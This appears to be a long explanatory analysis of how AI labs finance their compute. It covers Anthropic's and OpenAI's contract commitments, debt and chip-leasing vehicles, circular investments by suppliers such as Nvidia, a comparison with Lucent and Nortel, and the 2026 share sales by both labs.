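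Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion. That is roughly half of the latest total, and some of the contracts outside Tully's count may also be fixed. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum it promised Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can drop capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered, but otherwise it can leave its Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaks it.

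SpaceX's contract is much easier to end. Capefearadvisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that either side could end the original agreement, worth $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice. Later deals raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. If the later deals have the same notice period, they make up almost two thirds of the amount that, by Tully's count, Anthropic could cancel.

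The least flexible commitments are some of the power contracts. Anthropic leases Broadcom's equipment for five years, but some of its power and data center agreements run for 20. Under those agreements, it must pay whether or not it uses the power, and cover fuel costs without a cap. A lab on these terms that failed after six years could return its chips and still owe 14 years of electricity payments.

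OpenAI has not published an equivalent list. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which included plans as well as firm contracts. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030, and it appears to have raised that target to $856 billion in a July presentation.

OpenAI's signed commitments can be roughly estimated from its suppliers' accounts. An analysis quoted in *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) found that Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon had about $2.1 trillion of contracted future revenue in mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic owed about half of it, or $1.05 trillion, including roughly $300 billion that OpenAI owed Oracle. Subtracting Anthropic's $276 billion of minimum payments leaves about $770 billion for OpenAI. The true figure could be lower, because Google's total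 also includes sales of chips that Anthropic will use through other companies.

### How long could Anthropic pay if its revenue stalled?

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to keep paying its suppliers even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. Of the $901 billion, $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's late-2026 pace. The company will have to pay $452 billion in total by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first year.

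Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, and its costs apart from compute stayed at about $5.6 billion a quarter. It would take in $289 billion and need about $547 billion, leaving a gap of $258 billion. Its $147 billion in reserves and credit, plus the more than $100 billion it raised when it listed its shares, would cover almost all of that. It could keep paying its costs until almost the end of 2030 without sales growth. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out around the middle of 2029.

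This calculation assumes that the commitments cover all the compute Anthropic needs, that payments after the first year are spread evenly, and that Anthropic signs no new contracts. Even so, it shows that a lab that has already raised money can go several years without the growth it planned for.

Anthropic could use unsold capacity for research at little extra cost, as a hyperscaler could with idle chips. Its commitments could therefore keep training going in 2028, even though they endanger the company in 2030.

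Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned its purchases around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expected to do better about nine times out of ten. But its purchase commitments, plus leases that had not yet begun, totaled at most $105 billion at the end of that month. It signed most of its current obligations after its revenue took off, and a cautious forecast made during such rapid growth could still be far too high.

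### How much more will lenders provide?

By mid-2026, AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade debt, according to Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, quoted in DSHR's Blog. The share depends on which borrowers count as AI companies, since a bond from Amazon can also pay for warehouses. But the individual loans were very large. *Apollo Muscles In on Wall Street’s Turf With $300 Billion of Loans* (Benitez, 2026) lists $38 billion for Oracle's data centers and $35 billion for Anthropic's chips, compared with $49 billion for the merger of two film studios.

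According to SiliconANGLE, Broadcom was seeking $60 billion to $70 billion in senior debt for another chip financing, and perhaps $30 billion in junior debt, which together would be nearly three times the first deal. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028, which would take about $700 billion at the first deal's price per gigawatt.

So much lending to one industry worries regulators. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned in its 2026 annual report that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing" and a long slump in investment. It compared the boom with British railways in the 1840s and the dot-com companies of the 1990s, when investors put more money into a real technological breakthrough than they could get back. It said companies might be overspending because each believed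 that only a few would survive. It added that shortages of chips and electricity lead companies to sign long contracts, which increase their losses if demand disappoints.

In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as debt. It warned that if AI companies' share prices fell sharply, losses on those loans could spread through the financial system.

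Two months earlier, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, had said that the AI boom could end in a bust like the dot-com crash but probably wouldn't cause a wider financial crisis. One of his main reasons was that companies were paying for the boom with their own cash instead of debt. A year later, they were relying much more on debt.

These warnings are mainly about the damage a bust would do to banks, investors and economic growth, but they matter for AI research too. A lab that needs new loans to repay old ones depends on lenders' confidence in the whole industry. If one large borrower failed, lenders might refuse to renew loans even to labs whose sales were still growing.

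### Who loses if the revenue doesn't arrive?

When a hyperscaler borrows by selling bonds, its shareholders lose first, because the company has to repay lenders before it can pay dividends or buy back shares. Bondholders lose only if the whole company can't pay. Cloud companies can also lose money through their contracts with labs. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, for example, Oracle would still owe money for data centers it had built to serve OpenAI.

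The losses on Anthropic's chip vehicle would fall in a set order. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed all $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $14 billion, about 40% of their cost. That money would go to the A1 and A2 lenders, who would still be owed $16 billion, which Broadcom would have to cover. The B lenders would lose their $4.5 billion and the owners their $0.8 billion. If the racks were worth nothing, Broadcom would pay its maximum of $29 billion, and the A lenders would lose $1 billion.

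The resale value of the racks is unknown. Cape Fear Advisors found no resale value for used chips listed in any of the companies' filings, and the price would probably be lowest when AI companies were failing and many lenders were selling at once. Campbell and Pau call the guarantee a bigger gamble for Broadcom than similar deals have been for Nvidia, which has much more money to absorb losses.

The machines would probably keep running. According to Epoch AI's figures, operating a data center costs about a tenth as much each year as its loan payments. A new owner who bought the equipment cheaply could rent it out at prices too low to have repaid the original loans.

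Machines still on order are less certain to arrive. The lenders to Anthropic's vehicle release their money in about 16 stages as racks are delivered, and they expected to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. If Anthropic defaulted before then, the lenders would have little reason to pay for the remaining racks. Broadcom could take over the lease on the installed racks and offer them to another company, which might use them to serve its customers instead of training new models.

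## Do circular deals among chip makers, clouds and AI labs bring in new money?

Broadcom guarantees the debt on Anthropic's chips because it profits from their sale. Other suppliers give the labs money directly. In a *circular deal*, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Microsoft set the pattern by investing more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, most of which OpenAI spent on Microsoft's cloud.

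### What suppliers promised and what they paid

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for the largest of these deals. Lichtenberg (2025) reported that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion while OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never turned the letter into a contract. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in December that the companies still had no definitive agreement. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) relays a report that talks broke down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the next day that the $100 billion "was never a commitment."

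Nvidia instead put $30 billion into the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in the spring of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In August, it agreed to support OpenAI further by guaranteeing up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio that will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively.

Amazon promised $50 billion in the same round. It had to buy $15 billion of shares on March 31, 2026, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. The other $35 billion depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, and the promise lapses at the end of 2028. OpenAI also agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027.

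AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, offered OpenAI shares in AMD instead of cash. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD chips, starting in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI receives the shares in stages as it installs the chips, and the last stage also requires AMD's share price to reach $600. The warrants work like a discount on the chips. OpenAI can sell the shares, in which case the cash would come from the investors who buy them. Issuing the shares leaves AMD's existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

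Anthropic has taken money from four of its suppliers. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) describes $8 billion that Amazon invested through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon also bought $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. In total, Amazon has promised up to $33 billion, some of it tied to milestones. Google already owned about 14% of Anthropic when it promised up to $40 billion more in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that $10 billion of that was immediate and the other $30 billion depended on milestones. In November 2025, Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, to run on Nvidia chips.

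These investments are much smaller than what Anthropic has promised its suppliers in return:

| Supplier | Investment promised | Anthropic's minimum payments | Investment as a share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $33 billion | $110 billion | 30% |
| Google | Up to $40 billion, excluding earlier stakes | $121 billion | 33% |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | $45 billion | 11% |
| Total | Up to $78 billion | $276 billion | 28% |

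Even if all three companies invest everything they promised, Anthropic has to get about $198 billion from other sources, so suppliers getting their own money back can't explain most of these contracts.

It is harder to tell which dollars paid for what. Anthropic received $10 billion from Amazon and an immediate $10 billion from Google in the spring of 2026, and about $33 billion from customers in the first nine months of the year. Its compute bill for those nine months was $18.8 billion. It could have paid that with either the cloud companies' money or its customers', so these totals don't show whether the financing was circular.

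### A $10 billion circle

In a simplified example of such a deal, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on cloud services. The cloud company then spends $6 billion of that on chips that cost the chip maker $1.8 billion to make.

| | Cash received | Cash paid | Change in cash | What it has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $6 billion | $11.8 billion | −$5.8 billion | Shares in the lab that cost $10 billion |
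| Lab | $10 billion | $10 billion | None | The results of $10 billion of computing |
| Cloud company | $10 billion | $6 billion | +$4 billion | The chips, and $4 billion for power, buildings, staff and profit |
| Chip maker's suppliers | $1.8 billion | – | +$1.8 billion | Payment for making the chips |

The lab gets $10 billion of computing, but the chip maker spends only $5.8 billion in cash. The other $4.2 billion of the lab's funding is the chip maker's profit margin on the chips. The $5.8 billion is new money for the lab because it comes from profits the chip maker earned from other customers.

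The example assumes a gross margin of 70%. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and at that margin the net cost would fall to $5.5 billion. At a margin of 40%, it would be $7.6 billion.

The saving also depends on whether the chip maker could have sold the chips elsewhere. If they would otherwise have gone unsold, the deal costs the chip maker $5.8 billion. If another customer would have paid $6 billion in cash for them, the chip maker gives up that sale and the deal costs it the full $10 billion. Nvidia reported supply constraints in the summer of 2026, so its investments at that time probably affected which companies got chips more than they increased the total supply. Circular deals would save the most in a slump, when chips are hard to sell.

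A slump would also reduce the profits that fund such deals. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, or about $261 billion at a yearly rate. Suppose its profits from other customers fell by three quarters, to $65 billion a year. Suppose also that it used circular deals on the terms above to cover one lab's whole research bill, starting from $20 billion a year. If the bill grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, Nvidia would pay about $83 billion over three years, less than half of its profits in that period. If the bill doubled each year, Nvidia would pay $162 billion over the three years, and its payments would exceed its profits in the third year. If the bill quadrupled each year, its payments would exceed its profits in the second year.

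A very profitable supplier could fund a lab at a moderate pace through several years of slow sales. But nobody outside the deal has bought anything from the lab. Once the lab has used its $10 billion of computing, it needs another $10 billion worth, which the chip maker will supply only if it still expects the lab's shares to be worth something.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue could be its own money?

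Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, almost twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Its revenue over those months was about $294 billion. If all the money it invested had come back as chip orders, those orders would account for about a fifth of that revenue.

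The true share could be lower, because some of the money went to companies that don't buy Nvidia's chips. It could also be higher, because Nvidia's investment in a young company may make lenders more willing to lend to it, and the company can spend the loans on chips too.

In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gave an older, larger figure that is probably misleading, because it counted $40.6 billion of marketable securities among Nvidia's purchases of partners' shares. Companies usually keep spare cash in marketable securities such as government bonds, and Nvidia held about $39 billion of marketable debt securities at the end of that fiscal year. The $17.5 billion it spent on securities of private companies, up from $1.5 billion the year before, better shows how fast its dealmaking was growing.

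Nvidia also supports its sales by agreeing to rent back the equipment it sells to *neoclouds*, smaller companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. Under agreements that Nvidia introduced in mid-2026, it commits to renting a neocloud's capacity, usually for six years. The neocloud can rent that capacity to somebody else at a better price at any time, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. Nvidia therefore owes little if the neocloud finds other customers, but has to pay for the capacity itself if it doesn't.

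### Effects on reported revenue and valuations

In the $10 billion example, the chip maker reports $6 billion of revenue and the cloud company reports $10 billion. A single investment has produced $16 billion of reported sales without any purchase from outside the circle. The chip maker also reports a gross profit of $4.2 billion, even though its cash has fallen by $5.8 billion. Under normal accounting, the investment counts as an asset instead of a cost, so it doesn't reduce profit unless the shares lose value.

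Circular deals can also raise the price of a lab's shares. An ordinary investor who pays $10 billion for shares needs them to be worth at least $10 billion to break even. A chip maker that pays the same gets $4.2 billion back through its sales, so it breaks even if the shares are worth $5.8 billion, provided it couldn't have sold the chips otherwise. It can pay up to 72% more than the shares are worth without losing money. Amazon and Nvidia, which both have this incentive, promised $80 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's spring round, or about two thirds, at a valuation of $852 billion.

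There is no sign in later prices that the suppliers overpaid. In November 2026, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with money from SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX (Ehsan 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). SoftBank isn't entirely independent, because its affiliate SB Energy is building OpenAI's Ohio campus. Anthropic's stock market listing is better evidence, because investors with nothing to sell to Anthropic could decide whether to buy shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation.

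When a lab raises money at a higher share price, companies that already own shares record a gain. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. A year later, AWS's operating profit had grown by 55%, but Amazon's net income fell slightly, mainly because it had no similar gain, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which one investor raised the value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in one quarter.

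Some of these gains appear as losses in the lab's accounts, as capefearadvisors explains. If a lab has issued notes that convert into shares, a higher share price increases what it owes the holders. This probably explains most of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 that Parekh (2026) found in reports about Anthropic's draft prospectus, since the company's operating loss was only $0.7 billion. Neither the gain nor the loss moves cash, but a gain can raise the investor's share price, which makes it cheaper for the investor to raise cash.

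AMD's shares rose by almost a quarter on the day its deal with OpenAI was announced, which added about $60 billion to its market value. At the new price, all the shares that OpenAI might eventually receive, about a tenth of the company, were worth about $33 billion. AMD's existing shareholders were therefore richer on paper even after allowing for the shares promised to OpenAI.

### How trouble at one company would spread

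If the lab in the example fails after a year, the chip maker loses a customer worth $4.2 billion a year in gross profit and also its $10 billion of shares in the lab. If it had only sold chips, it would lose only the customer. Osmonbekov reported that James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, described Nvidia as "double exposed" in this way.

The damage would then reach companies that had no connection with the lab. The cloud company would lose a tenant and order fewer chips. The chip maker would have less profit to invest, so it would turn down another lab that was counting on its money, and that lab would cut its own cloud spending. Share prices would also fall, making it harder for all of them to raise money elsewhere.

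Some of the investment is also conditional. Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI depends on OpenAI meeting milestones or listing its shares, and Google's $30 billion for Anthropic depends on Anthropic meeting milestones. A lab whose progress or sales had stalled would be less likely to qualify, so this $65 billion is a poor substitute for revenue if adoption disappoints.

The companies are also connected through their sales. Microsoft invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it and buys its models. Parekh says that Microsoft and Meta had already reduced their spending on Claude by October 2026. A supplier under pressure to save cash can therefore hurt a lab by buying less from it, even if it keeps all its shares in the lab.

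A mild version of this happened in the fall of 2026. Falling prices for AI stakes reduced Alphabet's profit in October, and its shares fell sharply. Nvidia's shares lost about a fifth of their value in a month. OpenAI was raising money at the time, and Ehsan reported that after the sell-off the round ended up smaller and at a lower price, although OpenAI disputed press reports that it had asked for a higher one. The labs' revenue kept growing, which suggests that a fall in confidence can reduce their funding even if they keep their customers.

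Nvidia could absorb large losses on its shareholdings. It had $99 billion of equity investments in July 2026. If their value halved, Nvidia would lose about $50 billion, less than it earned in the October quarter. Lost sales would hurt much more. If its data center revenue fell by half, it would lose about $40 billion of gross profit every quarter.

Nvidia's purchase commitments are a greater danger than its stakes in labs. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier. At its October rate of sales, those commitments would cover more than three years of production costs. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, but in a slump it would still have to pay for components it no longer needed while its customers were asking for help.

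### Lucent and Nortel

Telecom equipment makers made similar deals in the late 1990s, lending money to new telephone and internet companies that spent it on the lenders' equipment. By 2000, Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing, or roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nortel, its Canadian competitor, had promised perhaps half as much.

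One of Lucent's borrowers was Winstar, which offered businesses wireless connections to the telephone network. In 1998, Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million, after Lucent refused to lend it more. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could report higher sales.

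Dozens of other young telecom companies failed in the same few years, and Lucent and Nortel wrote off billions of dollars. Both manufacturers' sales also collapsed, because the bankrupt borrowers had been their customers. Lucent's credit rating fell to junk in 2001. Its revenue dropped from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $12 billion in 2002, partly because it had spun off some divisions.

Nvidia's support for its customers is larger than Lucent's was, even relative to sales. Its equity stakes, promised investments, guarantees, and agreements to rent capacity from neoclouds total about $270 billion, or nearly 60% of its yearly revenue at the October rate. That total exaggerates the difference from Lucent, because some of the stakes are in companies that aren't customers and most of the guarantees take effect only when data centers open later in the decade.

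Nvidia is much safer than Lucent was when measured against profits. The $270 billion is about one year of Nvidia's earnings, while Lucent's $8 billion was several years of its own. Lucent's operations were producing almost no cash when it made the loans, so it had to borrow to lend. Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, but it also spent $61.2 billion over nine months on share buybacks, which it could stop at any time.

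It also matters whether the supplier lends money or buys shares. Winstar had to repay its loans on a schedule and went bankrupt when it couldn't. A lab that sells shares to its supplier has no repayment date, so it can survive a few bad years as long as it can pay its other bills. Nvidia's guarantees are closer to Lucent's loans, because Nvidia has to pay when a customer defaults.

Nvidia also gives some customers time to pay, as Lucent did. Those with investment-grade credit ratings can sometimes take 90 days to a year. Between January and July 2026, the amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion, or from about 51 days of sales to about 60. The nine-day increase is small, and large orders late in a quarter could explain it. A much longer delay would suggest that Nvidia was keeping its sales up by lending to customers who were short of cash.

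### Are suppliers financing demand or creating it?

In its quarterly report for July 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds and labs have plenty of demand and need more computing, and lack only the credit ratings to sign long leases or borrow cheaply. A supplier may know better than a bank whether such a customer is a good risk, because it can see who is ordering chips and how quickly each buyer puts them to use. If the supplier also has more cash than it can use in its own factories, investing in those customers may be sensible.

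In August 2026, Huang said that one lab had driven the building boom a year earlier and that many new ones had since joined it (Nvidia, 2026). Kress, who became interim chief executive that fall, told analysts that Nvidia looks closely at a customer's plans before helping to finance a data center. Both have an obvious interest in describing the demand as real. Even Kisner, who warned about the double exposure, thought Nvidia could afford its investments, though he added that the markets had rewarded it for making them.

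The labs' accounts are a better test than these statements. If customers outside the circle pay most of a lab's costs, its suppliers are helping it grow faster than it could alone, but if those customers pay only a small part, the suppliers may be buying their own products. In the third quarter of 2026, customers covered 97% of Anthropic's operating expenses but a little less than half of OpenAI's costs. It is much more plausible that suppliers are buying their own products in OpenAI's case, though its customers were still paying $40 billion a year.

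Telecom companies borrowed to lay fiber that mostly sat idle, whereas AI chips became more expensive to rent in early 2026. Rental prices would hardly have risen if suppliers had been paying for computers that nobody needed. However, much of the demand came from the labs, which spent some of the money from their suppliers on research, so high rental prices don't prove that there are enough paying customers.

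Another sign would be whether investors that don't sell chips or cloud services put in money on the same terms. In August 2026, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large financial firms meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Nvidia may guarantee part of the equipment's later value on some projects. The firms would be judging demand for themselves if they lent without that guarantee, but mostly relying on Nvidia's profits if they required it on every project.

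The agreements with neoclouds should provide more direct evidence, because Nvidia's obligation shrinks whenever somebody else rents the capacity. That obligation fell from $36 billion in July 2026 to $32 billion in October. Nvidia's payments aren't due to begin until the fiscal year starting in February 2027, so the fall may only reflect changes to the contracts. Once payments begin, any that Nvidia makes for computers it doesn't need will be a sign that it built ahead of customer demand.

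## Will shareholders keep funding labs that lose money?

Chip makers and cloud companies get part of their investment back through sales to the labs. Most other shareholders get nothing unless their shares become more valuable or the lab starts paying dividends. They can still have good reasons to fund years of losses.

### What a long shot is worth

An investor who only wants a good return should buy shares in a lab if:

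*p × W ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ > V*

Here *V* is the lab's valuation, which is the price the investor pays per share times the number of shares. *W* is the company's value if it succeeds, *p* is the chance of success, and *t* is the number of years until then. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly return the investor requires for waiting and taking the risk. The formula holds if a failed lab is worth nothing and the lab never issues more shares.

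Safe Superintelligence, the startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a valuation of $32 billion in July 2026 and no revenue. Suppose success would make it worth $10 trillion in ten years, and investors require a return of 15% a year. Money growing at 15% a year quadruples in ten years, so the expected value of the company in ten years has to exceed about $130 billion, which requires a 1.3% chance of success. An investor who puts the chance at 2% should buy, even though the lab will probably fail and may earn nothing for a decade.

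The same reasoning doesn't work for OpenAI at a $1.25 trillion valuation, because it would need a 51% chance of reaching $10 trillion. If the chance were 1.3%, success would have to be worth about $390 trillion, more than three times the world's annual economic output. OpenAI would keep some value if it fell short, which lowers the required chance a little. But unlike investors in a small lab, its investors still need a business that will probably work.

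Slow adoption makes *t* larger. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst quoted in NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), said that radios went from about 10% of American homes to 90% within a decade, while washing machines took several decades. He didn't know which path AI would follow in business. If a company would be worth $1.25 trillion today with a payoff in ten years, it would be worth only about $310 billion with the same payoff in twenty, even if every investor remained certain that it would eventually succeed.

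### How much of the company a year of losses costs

A lab that covers its losses by selling new shares leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the company, which is called *dilution*. The new investors' part is the money they put in divided by the valuation including that money. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. If it raised that much every year and its valuation never changed, the cost to its owners would be:

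| Valuation | Part of the company sold each year | Left to the original owners after five years |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250 billion | 3.6% | 83% |
| $600 billion | 7.5% | 68% |
| $300 billion | 15% | 44% |
| $100 billion | 45% | 5% |

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, growth of less than 4% a year in the company's value is enough for the original owners to break even. At $300 billion, roughly the valuation after the ten-year delay above, they need about 18% a year. Investors who expect that much dilution will pay less for the shares, which makes the dilution worse.

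Fast growth in research costs would have a similar effect. If OpenAI's cash burn doubled every year and its valuation stayed at $1.25 trillion, it would have to sell 3.6% of itself in the first year, 7.2% in the second, 14.4% in the third and 28.8% in the fourth.

The arithmetic also depends on finding buyers for the shares. A valuation is based on the price a few investors paid for a small part of the company, and others may not buy another $45 billion of shares at that price every year.

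### Two share sales in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both sought money from shareholders in late 2026. Their fundraising is the closest thing so far to a test of whether investors will keep funding labs that lose money.

OpenAI burned $45 billion, Dina reports, about 80% more than it had forecast. It expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Including stock-based pay, it lost about $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter alone, more than Anthropic had lost since its founding.

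In September, OpenAI began seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. It then cut the target to as much as $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, though it has disputed reports that it sought a higher price than it got. Some investors reduced their planned contributions as the October deadline approached, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). OpenAI collected $11 billion in early November and gave investors more time to supply the rest. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that getting existing investors to contribute had taken "lots of arm twisting."

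Even the full $20 billion would cover only a little over five months of losses at the 2026 rate. In early December the round was still open, and OpenAI planned to list its shares in the first half of 2027. Two investors thought it might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic had no such trouble. On November 18 it sold 956 million new shares, more than it had planned, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. It also arranged to sell another $26 billion privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for a total of about $105 billion. NPR's total of more than $107 billion includes money from shares the founders sold, which goes to them.

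CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares began trading the next day at $111.50, 34% above the sale price, but had dropped to around $95 by mid-afternoon. By early December they were below the sale price, and the company's value had fallen from $1.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Some investors had earlier hoped for $2 trillion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
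|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| Money sought from investors | Up to $20 billion, with $11 billion secured | About $105 billion, all of it found |
| Part of the company for sale | 1.6% | 7% |
| Valuation at the sale | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
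| Valuation divided by yearly revenue | 31 | 22 |

### Does revenue explain the difference?

Investors were nervous about AI that autumn. When Anthropic sold its shares, the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11% since early October. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) partly attributes OpenAI's difficulties to the heavy selling of large technology stocks, but Anthropic faced the same weak market.

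Spending commitments don't explain the difference either. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments in July, according to a report cited in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Anthropic's commitments were about $900 billion by November.

Anthropic had one advantage unrelated to its accounts. Investors can buy its shares on a stock exchange and sell them the next day, whereas OpenAI's new investors may have to wait until it lists. This probably helped Anthropic a good deal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because investors already preferred Anthropic when both companies were private. In June, Fortune (2026) described intense demand for the $65 billion of shares that Anthropic had sold in May, and weaker demand for OpenAI shares in private trading.

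Revenue from customers covered almost all of Anthropic's costs, and its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by 77%. Yet OpenAI was seeking a valuation of 31 times its yearly revenue, while Anthropic got 22 times. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

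If investors had valued OpenAI at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic, OpenAI would have been worth about $880 billion, close to its valuation in the spring. The comparison is rough because the companies count sales through partners differently. At that price, raising $45 billion would have meant selling about 5% of the company. OpenAI's difficulty in autumn 2026 may therefore have been mostly about price, and a lab that accepts a lower price can often still raise the money.

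Investors' hesitation is also poor evidence that disappointing adoption drove them away, because OpenAI's sales were speeding up at the time. Since they hesitated even then, they would presumably have been much harder to persuade if sales had been flat.

Anthropic's success doesn't show that shareholders will pay for large losses either, since Anthropic was hardly making any. Mowshowitz calculated from its prospectus that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion, so its shareholders had mostly funded a reserve for future computing bills. Anthropic did warn them that it expected losses to continue, as Nolan reports, and they bought the shares anyway.

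OpenAI was already losing billions of dollars when it raised $122 billion in the spring, but the round is weaker evidence of shareholders' patience than it looks. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of that and the Japanese investment company SoftBank another $30 billion, so everybody else supplied about $12 billion. Although OpenAI may have turned some buyers away, investors with no other connection to the company have never come close to covering a year of its current losses in a single round.

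### Labs with little or nothing to sell

Several smaller labs have raised money before earning any revenue. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after it opened, at a valuation of $5 billion. It reportedly raised $2 billion more in spring 2025, at more than six times that valuation. CTech puts the company's total fundraising before July 2026 at more than $3 billion, which matches those two rounds. The data company PitchBook counted more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

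Nvidia then made an investment that both companies called "substantial". 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) cites press reports that put it at $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). The company had no plans to sell anything soon, and about 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

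Nvidia says it agreed to partner with SSI after getting rare access to the lab's secret research (NVIDIA, 2026). For Nvidia, promising research could replace sales as a reason to invest, though it also hopes to sell chips to the lab. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded in February 2025 by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion within months of opening. It later released a product, Tinker, for customizing AI models. In March 2026 Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount in Thinking Machines, which agreed to buy billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware (SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026)).

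Thinking Machines, however, failed to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion to $60 billion, Park (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation*. By September 2026 it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with about half of the money coming from Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*. The lower valuation was still more than three times that of a year earlier.

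Newer labs have raised smaller sums. Humans&, whose founders include former researchers from Anthropic and xAI, raised $480 million in January 2026, when it was a few months old. AMI Labs, started by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

Under the earlier assumptions (a 15% return and a $10 trillion success in ten years), investors in these labs need to believe in only a small chance of success:

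| Lab | Money raised | Valuation | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | More than $7 billion, plus Nvidia's reported $5 billion | $32 billion, before Nvidia's investment | 1.3% |
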